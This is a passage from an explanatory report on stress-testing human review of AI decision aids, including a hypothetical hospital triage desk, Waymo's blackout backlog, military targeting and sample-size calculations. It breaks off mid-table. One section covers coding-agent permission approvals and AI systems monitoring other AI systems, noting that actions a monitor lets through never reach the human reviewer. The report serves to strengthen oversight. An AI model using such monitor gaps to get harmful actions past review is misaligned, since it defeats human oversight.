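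The successor, MASH (the M stands for "Multi"), took place in Las Vegas in May 2026 and linked several tools. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026) describes three functions: identifying possible targets or threats, matching them with available forces, and generating plans. A chain like this can pass an early error to every later step. If each step were independently right 90% of the time, all three would be right only 73% of the time.

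Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis was continuing and that early trends showed much faster decisions. A captain who took part said that his team completed five or six tasks an hour instead of one, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美空軍與太空軍聯手AI實驗 決策效率提升數倍* (2026). This is one participant's estimate, with no figure for how many tasks the team got right. The Air Force ran another DASH in July 2026 and collected data on workload, according to ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*. Lower workload would be welcome, but it could also mean that a crew had stopped checking the plans.

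A few changes would make such an exercise a test of the decision structure. The organisers would give crews with and without the tools the same problems and time limit. They would put a single subtle fault in some plans, such as a camera that can't see through the forecast cloud. The clock would stop when a crew committed to a plan, and judges who didn't know where the plan came from would decide whether it would work.

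## Testing whether the structure holds at large scale

A deadline leaves the nurse less time for one decision. A larger number of cases can do the same, because each patient has to wait for the ones ahead. Four things change as volume grows:

- **Queues.** Waiting times grow much faster than the number of cases.
- **Attention.** People who fall behind spend less time on each case and check less.
- **Rarity of errors.** If a model is wrong once in 1,000 cases, a service with 10,000 cases a day gets ten errors daily. A reviewer who checks 100 of those cases a day sees one error every ten days, on average.
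- **Common-mode failure.** If everyone relies on the same model, one fault can mislead all of them at once, or flood them all with work.

### The queue at the desk

The simplest model of a queue assumes that cases arrive at random moments, that the time each one takes also varies randomly (both following what statisticians call an exponential distribution), and that one person takes them in order of arrival. If she can handle c cases an hour and a cases arrive, then in the long run:

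mean time from opening to decision = 1 ÷ (c − a) hours

share decided within t hours = 1 − e^(−(c − a) × t)

At the invented desk, a case takes the nurse five minutes on average, so c is 12.

| Cases arriving per hour | 6 | 9 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the nurse's time in use | 50% | 75% | 92% |
| Mean time from opening to decision | 10 min | 20 min | 60 min |
| Decided within 30 minutes | 95% | 78% | 39% |

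At 11 cases an hour, the nurse still has enough time on average to decide them all. The delay comes from uneven arrivals. When four cases open together, a queue forms, and she has almost no spare time to clear it. She can't use a quiet 15 minutes to decide cases that haven't opened yet.

The desk meets mark (c), deciding 90% of cases within 30 minutes, at the normal rate of six cases an hour, but fails it above about 7.4. It also fails at the normal rate if each case takes six minutes instead of five, because only 86% of cases are then decided in time. So a new screen that takes one more minute to read could cause the desk to fail.

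Real queues differ from the model. If every case took exactly five minutes, the mean time at 11 arrivals an hour would be about 33 minutes instead of 60. If cases arrived in clusters, it would be longer than 60. The 60 minutes is also a long-run average. A queue this close to capacity takes many hours to build up, so a two-hour test that starts with no one waiting would greatly understate the delay.

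Suppose arrivals then jump to 24 for one hour. The nurse decides 12 cases, and about 12 are still waiting at the end of the hour. Once arrivals return to six, the backlog shrinks by six cases an hour and clears in two hours.

Most of the late decisions come after the surge. If cases arrive at even intervals and each takes five minutes, about 20 of the 36 patients who arrive in those three hours wait more than 30 minutes for a decision, and seven of the 20 arrive after the surge has ended. A tester who stopped at the end of the first hour and counted only decided cases would find 11 of 12 (92%) within the limit, so the desk would seem to pass mark (c).

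### Running a surge test

The tester first identifies what could cause a surge, because cases that arrive together often have something in common. At the desk, a data feed that comes back after an interruption might open dozens of cases at once, or a software update might let smaller changes in readings open a case. The tester runs the surge once with an ordinary mix of recorded patients and once with the mix the cause would produce. Comparing the two runs separates the effect of volume from the effect of harder cases.

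Before the surge, the tester raises the steady rate in steps, for example from six to nine to 11, with different nurses at each step. The recordings should include emergencies early, in the middle and at the end of the queue, some of them with wrongly low scores. A nurse with 12 cases waiting will probably take the highest scores first. That is sensible when the scores are right, but an emergency with a wrongly low score goes to the back of the queue. The nurse then sees the patient later, and the score misleads her when she does.

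The trial continues until the queue is back to normal. Every five minutes, the tester notes how many cases are waiting. For each case, the record shows when it opened, when the nurse began, what she decided and whether the score was right. A case counts as late if the nurse hasn't decided it by the limit. Liu asks testers to report process measures that help explain the result. In this trial, those are the order in which the nurse takes the cases and the minutes she spends on each.

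Those minutes matter because the nurse may keep up by rushing. If she cuts her time to three minutes a case, about four cases are waiting when the surge ends, and she clears them in under 20 minutes. But in the previous section's invented figures, nurses with a three-minute limit recognised 30% of emergencies that had a wrong score, compared with 68% without a score. The desk could therefore pass mark (c) during a surge while failing mark (b) badly.

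The test should also cover the rule for calling for help. Suppose the desk calls a second nurse when five cases are waiting, and she needs 15 minutes to arrive. The queue reaches five after 25 minutes, so she starts at minute 40 with eight waiting, and the queue stops growing. Nobody waits more than about 20 minutes for their turn. If the threshold is ten cases instead of five, she arrives after the surge is over.

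Sharing work in a larger group also helps with ordinary randomness. If two nurses take 12 cases an hour from one queue, each case takes just under seven minutes on average, including the wait. If each nurse has a separate queue of six cases an hour, the average is ten minutes. Sharing helps because some people are free while others are busy, so the benefit shrinks when one event affects every ward.

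### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In some cases, a car also asks a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to proceed and waits in place for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests and a backlog that delayed some answers.

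Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission in a filing that some signals were already out by noon, but that its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual volume and the answers slowed. The company suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Nine minutes earlier, according to Mass Transit (2026), the mayor had texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire.

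The filing counts 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo warns that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In more than 96% of the 1,593 stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports "over 1500" stalled robotaxis, probably because it counted stops as cars. It also reports that someone had to retrieve 63 cars, which matches the remaining 4% of stops. It says Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires.

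News reports attribute the delays to a surge of requests, but they mostly repeat Waymo's explanation. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) quotes the company's public statement, and Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative gave the regulator the same reason. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* adds that the cars lost contact when the mobile network failed, a cause missing from Waymo's explanation of the stoppages. The difference matters to a tester because more remote staff would shorten a queue but could not reach a car with no connection.

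Waymo told the city that about 70 people are available at any time to help its whole fleet. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) puts the fleet at more than 2,500 cars, which would mean roughly 36 cars per person. This estimate is rough because not every car is on the road at once and Waymo declined to tell the city the actual ratio. If each car needed one minute of help per hour, a person with 36 cars would be busy 60% of the time and could usually answer quickly. If a blackout doubled the need, each person would have 72 minutes of work every hour, and the queue would grow until requests fell.

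Asking for confirmation at a dark signal is reasonable for one car. The problem arose because hundreds of cars running the same software did it in the same blackout. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. Those outages in effect tested the system with small surges of requests, which did not show what would happen in a large surge.

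A backlog on the road can also create more work. According to an analysis by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free certain cars first. Treating every request as independent would not reveal the right order. At the hospital desk, a ward that has heard nothing for 20 minutes may phone again, and each call takes the nurse away from the queue. People playing the wards in a surge test should therefore phone again when they have to wait.

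Waymo told the city that the surge had also delayed answers on the hotline for first responders. In one case, city staff waited almost an hour. A hospital should check whether urgent calls to the desk depend on the same nurse as routine cases.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Tests of how well a single car crosses a dark junction would not have found that kind of failure. A more useful test would simulate several hundred cars in a blackout, send their requests to the normal number of remote staff, and measure when answers become too slow and how soon somebody suspends the service.

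Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which should bring an earlier response. It has also added a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. Both measures deal with blackouts, but the next surge may have another cause. Koopman wants regulators to require proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the city's mayor asked for statewide standards in July 2026, after gridlock involving Waymo cars during the Fourth of July celebrations. That gridlock may have had different causes.

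### Rare errors and planted cases

People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for tools, in a simplified version of baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

Part of the reason is that searchers stop sooner when most searches find nothing. They also need stronger evidence before they report a target. This is not simply carelessness, because if only one bag in a million contains a bomb, an ambiguous shape is almost certainly harmless. A screener who treated every such shape as a bomb would repeatedly shut down the airport over false alarms.

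This makes it risky to assume that reviewers will catch the same share of errors when the model's error rate changes. Suppose a model is wrong in 500 of 10,000 cases and reviewers catch 60% of the errors, so 200 get through. A better model is wrong in only 50. If reviewers still caught 60%, 20 errors would get through, but if they now catch 30%, 35 do. The better model is still much safer, but reviewers catch fewer of its errors than the hospital would have predicted from the first test.

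Airports use threat image projection to measure how well screeners detect rare threats. The X-ray machine adds the image of a weapon or bomb to the picture of a real bag. If the screener reports it, the software identifies the threat as artificial and removes it so she can judge the real bag. If she doesn't, the software records a miss and notifies her. Testers know where every artificial threat is, so they can easily calculate the share that screeners catch. Doing the same for real bombs is nearly impossible because there are so few.

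The hospital could do the same by adding recorded emergencies with wrong low scores to the nurse's ordinary cases. The software would have to intercept the call before it reached a doctor. Staff should know that some cases are planted, but not which ones. The tester should also avoid adding cases when the queue is long, since they could delay real patients.

Planted cases make errors less rare, so the measured catch rate will tend to be too high. If the model misses one emergency in every 1,000 cases and the tester plants nine more, the nurse sees ten times as many missed emergencies as usual. Planting fewer cases reduces this problem, but the test then takes longer. The planted cases also have to look real. If their records were always unusually complete, nurses could learn to spot them by that rather than by signs of an emergency. As in the earlier tests, testers should also count false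 alarms.

### What an approval rate shows

AI agents, which carry out tasks such as writing and running software, create their own review problem when they request permission for individual actions. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of its permission requests. This figure is not evidence that people approve requests without looking or that the agent is 93% reliable.

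Suppose an agent requests permission for 1,000 actions, ten of which would do harm, and a reviewer approves 930. The 70 she rejects could include all ten harmful actions or none. If she rejected 70 at random, she would catch fewer than one harmful action on average. A reviewer who made no mistakes would approve 99% of these requests, and one who always pressed "approve" would approve 100%, so a high approval rate alone can hardly distinguish the two.

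If reviewers approve most requests and most of the approved actions are harmless, they spend much of their time confirming actions that didn't need confirmation, which gives them a reason to stop reading the requests. To find out whether they have stopped, the tester plants harmful actions among the ordinary ones and records how many harmful actions the reviewers reject, how many harmless ones they reject, and how long they take. The planted actions must run in an isolated copy of the system in case a reviewer approves them.

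Reducing the number of requests would give the reviewer more time for each one, but then something else has to choose what she sees. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports testimony that Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. He said that agents' speed and volume often make detailed human supervision impossible, and that companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. This is an expert's assessment, not a measurement of reviewers. If the reviewer reads only the actions that the monitoring AI flags, her approval rate doesn't cover the ones it let through. The tester therefore has to plant harmful actions among those the monitor screens and count how many reach her.

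### Many reviewers, one model

A hospital worried about missed emergencies might have two nurses judge each patient. If each nurse misses 20% of emergencies and their errors are independent, meaning that one nurse's mistake about a patient doesn't make the other's more likely, both will miss only 4% (0.20 × 0.20). Independence is already doubtful when the nurses have the same training, and more so when they see the same score.

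Suppose that two nurses see the same score but otherwise err independently, each missing as many emergencies as in the earlier invented figures:

| | Share of emergencies | One nurse misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score is right | 95% | 7% | 0.5% |
| Score is wrong | 5% | 35% | 12.3% |
| All | 100% | 8.4% | 1.1% |

If the two nurses' misses were independent, both would miss 0.7% of emergencies (8.4% squared). The actual figure is about 1.5 times as high, and more than half of these shared misses come from the 5% of emergencies with a wrong score. The gap widens with more reviewers, and the chance that five nurses all miss an emergency is about 60 times what independence would predict. If the cause is a frozen reading that nobody at the desk can recognize as wrong, adding reviewers there would barely help.

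Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, tested how wrong advice from a shared AI affects groups. Seventeen people watched a simulated drone flight in virtual reality and had a few seconds to decide whether each object on the ground was a target. A coloured marker showed the AI's opinion. One AI was faster, and the other was more accurate. Baker and colleagues then combined the recorded answers into simulated teams of up to eight people, weighting each answer according to how quickly it came.

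| | One person | Team of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Fast AI, right advice | 87% | 99% |
| Slow AI, right advice | 90% | 100% |
| Fast AI, wrong advice | 50% | 74% |
| Slow AI, wrong advice | 61% | 100% |

When the AI's advice was right, combining eight people's answers almost eliminated errors. When the fast AI's advice was wrong, a quarter of the team's answers were still wrong. Baker and colleagues attribute this to correlated errors, because instant advice led people to copy it before they had looked properly. The slow AI gave them time to form their own impression, so fewer of them made the same mistake.

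The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate it from other explanations. Individuals were also less accurate with the fast AI's wrong advice, and a group of people who are each right half the time gains nothing from a simple majority vote, even if their errors are independent. The two AIs differed in both speed and accuracy, so either could have caused the difference. The teams never met, and the millions of simulated decisions recombine the answers of the same 17 people, so the results are much less certain than they would be with millions of independent decisions.

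A hospital can measure the overlap by giving several nurses the same patients, working out how often each nurse misses an emergency, and comparing how often two nurses miss the same emergency with the product of their individual miss rates. The comparison has to include cases with wrong scores, because shared errors are most likely there. If two nurses both miss 12% of emergencies when the product is 4%, the second nurse is a much weaker safeguard than the hospital assumed in its staffing plan.

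Hiding the score from the second nurse would make the check more independent. With the figures above, both nurses would then miss 7% of the emergencies with a wrong score (0.35 × 0.20), instead of 12.3%. But they would miss 1.7% of all emergencies, compared with 1.1% when both see the score, because the second nurse would lose the benefit of correct scores. The better arrangement depends on how often the model is wrong and whether its errors could suddenly become more frequent. A second AI in place of the second nurse would provide an independent check only if its errors differed from the first model's, which the hospital can test in the same way.

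### The September 2026 hearing on military targeting

Military targeting raises the same problems with much higher stakes. On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

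*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses warned members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI supports. Their testimony does not establish that reviewers have stopped checking targets. Just Security, a law and policy journal, similarly argues that faster recommendations about more targets leave less time to review each one and to assess the risk to civilians.

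Military leaders, by contrast, distinguish between AI that supports the steps leading to a strike and AI that controls them, in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, says in remarks broadcast by Democracy Now! that people will always make the final decision on what to shoot, and that AI can reduce processes that took hours or even days to seconds. His remarks are evidence of official policy and of how the military uses these tools, but neither they nor the witnesses' warnings measure human review.

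The two sides could both be right. Cooper is describing who has the authority to approve a strike, while the critics doubt whether that person has enough time and information to reject a bad one. If a system proposed 100 targets in an hour to one officer, she would have 36 seconds for each, though every strike would still need her approval. The seconds Cooper mentions may cover only sifting data, with a much longer review afterwards, so his statement doesn't show how much time reviewers have.

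An exercise could measure this without using real targets. The organisers would vary the number of proposals per hour and include some with a known fault, such as an old photograph of a building that has since become a school. They would record how long officers spend on each proposal, how many of the faulty ones they reject, and whether they can slow the flow when they fall behind. A second officer who sees the same photograph may repeat the first one's mistake, so some reviewers should also have a separate source, such as a recent image.

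## Combining the stressors into one test and deciding its size

The tests so far impose one stressor at a time, which makes the cause of a failure easy to find. On a bad shift, several stressors occur together, and the desk may fail under two that it can handle separately.

Suppose the invented desk gets nine cases an hour instead of six. At five minutes each, the nurse has 45 minutes of work in every hour. Now suppose the rate is normal but the oxygen readings are unreliable, so she phones the ward about every second case and spends four minutes on each call. That comes to 42 minutes an hour. She can keep up in either situation, though patients wait longer than usual. If both happen on the same night, she has 63 minutes of work in every hour, and the queue grows until she stops phoning. She then has to rely on readings she knows may be wrong and on a score the model calculated from them.

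### Stress and the clock in Melbourne

The effect of combined stressors on people can also differ from the sum of their separate effects. Doroc, Yadav and Murawski, in *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity*, tested 42 people, most of them university students, on two days. On one day, participants gave a speech and did mental arithmetic in front of two unresponsive observers, a standard way to cause stress. On the other day, they did easier versions of both tasks with nobody watching. After each session, they solved 72 problems. Each problem showed eight items with weights and values, and participants had up to 40 seconds to work out whether any selection would reach a target value without exceeding a weight limit.

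The main analysis covers the 27 people whose cortisol, a stress hormone, clearly rose. On problems they finished in time, a one-standard-deviation increase in cortisol went with a fall in accuracy of 0.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. On problems where they used all 40 seconds, the fall was 4.5 points.

Accuracy fell most on problems where the correct answer was "yes". In the stress session, people were about 25 points less accurate on these problems when they ran out of time, compared with about seven points in the control session. *Stressed and rushed?* (Doroc, 2026) reports that people who were both stressed and out of time got 57% of them right, barely better than guessing. These people said "no" more often, which helped them when "no" was correct, so their average accuracy fell by only five or six points.

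However, the researchers gave everyone 40 seconds and did not impose time pressure as a separate condition. People may have used all 40 seconds because they were already struggling. The team also found the pattern only after looking at the data, and Doroc says follow-up studies are under way. The experiment gives good reason to test stress and time pressure together, but it does not reliably predict how much harm they would do at a hospital desk, where the nurse also has an AI's advice.

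Evidence on how stress alone affects decisions is mixed. *Trait Anxiety Leads to "Better" Performance?* reports that acute stress impaired decisions under uncertainty, while *Acute stress does not affect economic behavior in the experimental laboratory* reports no effect. Laycock (2025), in *Complex Decision-Making Under Threat*, suggests that findings vary partly because the threat in many experiments is unrelated to the decision. At the desk, the pressure should therefore come from the shift itself, through waiting patients and a ringing phone.

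### Where to run the test

A hospital can choose among five settings. These ratings are rough and apply to the invented desk:

| Setting | What happens | Realism | Control | Cost | Risk to patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tabletop exercise** | Staff talk through a bad shift | Low | High | Low | None |
| **Replay of past cases** | Nurses judge recorded patients one at a time | Medium | High | Moderate | None |
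| **Simulator** | A recorded shift runs in real time on a copy of the desk | High | High | High | None |
| **Mixed live and simulated exercise** | Real wards and doctors respond to real and simulated patients | Very high | Medium | Very high | Some |
| **Shadow operation** | The model scores current patients, but nobody sees the scores | High for the model, none for its effect on nurses | Low | Low | Very low |

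A tabletop exercise can expose contradictory instructions or a missing phone list in an afternoon. It only records what people say they would do, so it can't show whether a tired nurse would notice a frozen reading. Replay can supply most of the trials for marks (a) and (b), which concern right and wrong scores. Combining the stressors usually requires a simulator, because the queue, the phone calls and the faulty data have to affect one another in real time.

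A realistic simulator may not put people under realistic pressure. *Performing when it matters*, a dissertation on military decision-making, found that a complex virtual battlefield did not reliably cause stress, while a simpler virtual-reality exposure to heights did. The tester should therefore ask nurses to rate how much pressure they feel and check that the ratings rise when the stressors increase.

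Mixed exercises show whether real doctors come when the nurse calls. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends this kind of testing, called "live, virtual, and constructive", for autonomous systems. A simulated emergency could draw a doctor away from a real one, so the hospital needs extra staff on duty and a signal that stops the exercise at once.

Shadow operation shows how often the model is wrong about the hospital's own patients, how often data fail, and how many cases open at once. It can't measure overreliance, because staff don't see the scores. The hospital must also decide beforehand what to do if a hidden score flags an emergency that staff seem to have missed.

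*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) recommends a version of shadow operation for military systems that are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate credibly. It compares the method to the training of medical residents. The system first does only its least risky task, under supervision, while recording what it would have done in riskier ones. If those recorded choices are good, it gets more responsibility and less supervision. At the desk, the model could begin by suggesting the order in which nurses review stable patients, while its emergency scores stay hidden.

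### The nuclear control room as a model

Nuclear power has an established procedure for testing people and equipment together. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes it in NUREG-0711, the guide its staff use to review control room designs. In the final test, called integrated system validation, crews work through simulated events, and the operator of the plant must show that the people, procedures, hardware and software together meet fixed performance requirements.

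The guide calls for a broad sample of conditions, including failed sensors, one fault that disables several systems, night work, and a sudden rush of signals after a quiet period. Some scenarios should provoke human errors to test whether the crew recovers. The guide also warns against choosing too many scenarios that are familiar, easy to run, or likely to go well.

One of its examples combines degraded input with ambiguity. A tube ruptures in a steam generator, and the radiation monitors that would normally reveal the leak have failed. The only signs are slight changes in pressure and water level, which could have other causes. The crew can treat the symptoms by following procedures, but they have to reason from their knowledge of the plant to identify the cause.

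Much of the guide would transfer directly to the desk:

- **The copy of the workplace** includes the controls that the scenario doesn't need, the usual noise, and data that arrive with the usual delays.
- **The script** fixes the starting conditions, the timing of each fault, the number of staff, the likely answers of people on the phone, and what ends the trial.
- **The test team** has never worked on the design, though it may belong to the same organisation.
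- **The measures** separate those that decide whether the design passes from those that only help to explain the result.
- **A pilot test** checks the method on people who will not take part in the real test.

The NRC does not accept a promise to work out these details later. It also expects applicants to allow a margin of error when they interpret the results, because performance may vary more at work than in the test.

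Testing in stages is better than waiting for a single final test, because faults are cheaper to fix early. The Idaho National Laboratory has described how nuclear utilities can apply the same checks throughout the design of a control room. A hospital could start with tabletop exercises and replays, then move to the simulator once the obvious faults are fixed.

The nuclear procedure is a better model for setting up a test than for deciding its size. The guide tells applicants to balance the scenarios deliberately instead of assigning them to crews at random, because random assignment removes bias only when there are many crews. Testing a few crews can show that a control room doesn't work, but it gives only a rough estimate of how often it will fail. An earlier report for the NRC lists sound statistical conclusions as one of four requirements for predicting real performance, along with a representative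 system, representative measures and a sound test design.

### Who should take part

The NRC wants licensed operators in these tests, rather than instructors or engineers. A hospital likewise needs its own nurses when the result depends on clinical knowledge or habits formed at work, as all four pass marks do. Students or office staff can still help find confusing buttons and faults in the test software.

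Substitutes could mislead the hospital in either direction. In the studies that Liu reanalysed, wrong advice reduced accuracy more among members of the public than among dermatologists, although the tasks differed. Medical experts are also needed to choose the cases and agree on the correct answers, but those experts should not then take part in the test.

The NRC excludes as test participants anyone who helped with the design or took part in earlier evaluations, and crews picked for their skill. The hospital should include night staff and recent starters in realistic numbers. Participants should not rehearse the test scenarios, but they need enough training for their performance to level off before the test. Otherwise, the results will partly measure how fast they learn.

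Simulated participants, such as a language model playing a nurse, can help testers run the software thousands of times, estimate queues and find combinations of stressors worth testing on people. They can't show how often real nurses follow a wrong score or overlook a frozen reading. If the tester programs a simulated nurse to follow wrong scores 30% of the time, the simulation will only reproduce that rate. A language model has no such fixed rate, but the tester would still have to compare it with real nurses before trusting its answers. The simulated experts in the Taiwan wargame, for example, rarely disagreed with one another.

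The nuclear guide allows test staff to play people outside the control room, using scripted answers. Similarly, a tester can play ward staff on the phone while a real nurse at the desk makes the decisions.

### Sixteen combinations, or eight

Suppose the hospital wants to combine four stressors: ambiguous cases, a shorter time limit, old oxygen readings and a higher arrival rate. If each is set to normal or severe, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. Every simulated shift includes right and wrong scores, so all 16 also test disagreement between the nurse and the model.

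Running all 16 combinations is called a full factorial design. It doesn't need 16 times as many trials to estimate the average effect of one stressor, because half of the shifts include that stressor and half don't. Measuring the extra harm two stressors do together takes about four times as many trials for an effect of the same size.

A half-size design uses eight shifts: one with no stressor, one with each of the six possible pairs, and one with all four. It is cheaper, but it can't tell some paired effects apart. Rocke (2025), in *Fractional Factorial Designs*, shows the same pattern in an experiment on the stability of a product. At the desk, the pairs in each row would be indistinguishable:

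| One pair | The other pair |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity and time limit | Old readings and arrival rate |
| Ambiguity and old readings | Time limit and arrival rate |
| Ambiguity and arrival rate | Time limit and old readings |

To measure the extra effect of combining ambiguity with a short time limit, the tester compares the four shifts that have both or neither with the four that have only one. The same comparison also measures the extra effect of combining old readings with arrival rate, because the shifts divide into the same two sets for that pair. Suppose nurses recognise 62% of emergencies in the first set and 70% in the second. The extra harm is the loss with both stressors minus the sum of the losses each causes alone, which is twice the gap between the sets, or 16 points. That harm could come from either pair or from both.

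The tester can settle this by running the other eight combinations. If only one pair of stressors is in doubt, two extra shifts may be enough. For ambiguous cases and the short time limit, the tester would run one shift with only the ambiguous cases and another with only the short time limit. Comparing these with the existing shifts that had both and neither would show that pair's effect while the other two stressors are normal.

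NIST, the US standards agency, notes that this design also mixes the effect of each single stressor with the joint effect of the other three. Such three-way effects may not be small, although testers often assume they are. In the Melbourne result, the largest loss appeared only when people were stressed, ran out of time and faced a problem whose answer was "yes". If three stressors together caused a similar loss at the desk, testers using the half-size design could attribute it to the fourth. The hospital might then hire a second nurse to deal with a high arrival rate when the real problem was the combination of the other three stressors.

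### Searching for the breaking point

Testing each stressor at only two levels doesn't show where the desk fails between those levels. Testing all four stressors at nine levels each would require 6,561 combinations, but a search can find a useful answer with far fewer.

The tester defines a scale from 0, a normal shift, to 8, the worst plausible one. In this invented example, each step up the scale adds half a case an hour, makes the oxygen readings two minutes older, shortens the time limit by two minutes and makes a few more patients ambiguous. The tester starts at the top and then repeatedly tests the midpoint between the highest level that passed and the lowest that failed:

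| Level tested | 8 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |

After four tests, the tester knows the breaking point is between levels 5 and 6. If the desk had passed at level 8, the search could have stopped there.

Next, the tester runs four more tests at level 6, each with a different stressor returned to normal. If the desk passes with a normal arrival rate but not with fresh readings, clearer cases or a longer time limit, reducing the workload is the most promising remedy.

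The search relies on performance getting worse as each stressor becomes more severe, which doesn't always happen. A nurse may ignore an oxygen reading that is wrong by 20 points because it is absurd, but believe one that is wrong by six. The tester should therefore first try each stressor alone at several levels. The search also increases all the stressors together, so the tester should add any other combination that the hazard analysis suggests is dangerous.

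Chance can also send the search in the wrong direction. Each step should use different nurses, as in the tests under time pressure, and the tester should repeat any result close to the limit. After the search, the tester repeats the tests on both sides of the breaking point with new nurses and cases. The DoD guidebook recommends automated searches for large test spaces, and simulated nurses could make one practical here. But the guidebook warns that testing possible paths to failure can produce false alarms and miss real faults, so people should confirm anything the automated search finds.

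### How many trials

Suppose the hospital wants to know how often nurses go back to using the score while the data feed is still frozen. If this never happens in 300 independent trials, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%, because at a rate of 1% the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

When a test has no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives the approximate 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate. With 30 trials, the limit is about 10%, so a clean result from a small test is weak evidence of safety. One failure in 300 trials raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

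Mark (b) requires a different calculation. The hospital has to compare nurses who see a wrong score with unaided nurses, in enough trials to rule out a loss of five percentage points.

Assume that both groups recognise 80% of emergencies, so that wrong scores do no harm at all. The hospital accepts a 2.5% chance of passing a desk whose true loss is exactly five points, and wants an 80% chance of passing one with no loss. These choices give the multipliers 1.96 and 0.84:

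trials per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.20) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,004

This assumes independent trials, but ten answers from one nurse tell the hospital less than one answer from each of ten nurses. A correction depends on the number of cases per nurse, m, and on the correlation between one nurse's results, r:

correction = 1 + (m − 1) × r

With ten cases per nurse and a correlation of 0.1, the correction is 1.9. Each group then needs about 1,907 trials, which requires 191 nurses, for a total of 382 nurses across both groups.

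All of these trials must be emergencies that the model scores wrongly. Each nurse's test also needs other patients, or she will learn that the score is always misleading. With 30 other patients added to the ten emergencies, the test would take each nurse 200 minutes, or almost 1,300 hours for all 382 nurses.

Doubling the number of wrong-score cases each nurse judges from ten to 20 reduces the number of nurses needed per group only from 191 to 146, and adding more cases can't reduce it below about 100. The pilot test should estimate the correlation, because with ten cases per nurse, a value of 0.2 instead of 0.1 would raise the requirement from 191 to 281 nurses per group.

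The calculation also rests on an optimistic assumption about the desk. If wrong scores really lower performance by two points, which mark (b) allows, the hospital would need about 2,890 independent trials per group to have the same chance of passing. The test also needs many different cases, to avoid the weakness of the nurse study, which used only ten patients.

Checking mark (b) separately in each of the 16 combinations would take more than 61,000 trials. Even a large hospital group could hardly run that many, so it should reserve the full-size test for the one or two combinations that matter most.

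### When the hospital cannot afford it

The best way to reduce the number of nurses needed is usually to have each nurse work both with and without the score, on different patients. Differences in skill between nurses then largely cancel out. If the better nurses are better by the same amount in both conditions, 91 nurses judging ten wrong-score emergencies in each condition would be enough, instead of 382. The test would need more nurses if they differ greatly in how readily they follow the score.

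The three-step trial can be even smaller, because it compares two answers from the same nurse about the same patient. If 10% of answers change between right and wrong, equally often in each direction, about 314 independent pairs of answers would be enough. The trial still needs the correction for several cases per nurse and a comparison group that sees the score from the start.

Several hospitals with the same desk could share the test. With ten hospitals, each would need to supply about 38 of the 382 nurses. The result would describe the average across the hospitals, so it could hide a serious problem at one of them.

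Allowing a loss of ten points instead of five would reduce the number of nurses needed to 48 per group. The larger loss means more harm, so allowing it is reasonable only if the people responsible for patients would accept it whatever the sample size. They should decide before seeing any results.

If none of these options is feasible, the hospital can still run a small test and report the uncertainty. With 20 nurses in each group and ten wrong-score cases per nurse, the 95% margin of error is about 11 points either way. A measured loss of two points would be compatible with a true loss of 13, so the desk could not pass mark (b) on that evidence.

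Showing that a desk is unsafe can take a smaller test than showing that it is safe. In the earlier example, nurses recognised 65% of emergencies with a wrong score and 80% without one. With 58 nurses in each group, the hospital would have an 80% chance of showing that the true loss exceeds five points. It needs 191 per group to rule out a loss that large at a desk where wrong scores do no harm.

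## Deciding what to do with the results

Suppose that the invented desk has been through the full test, with these results:

| Pass mark | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
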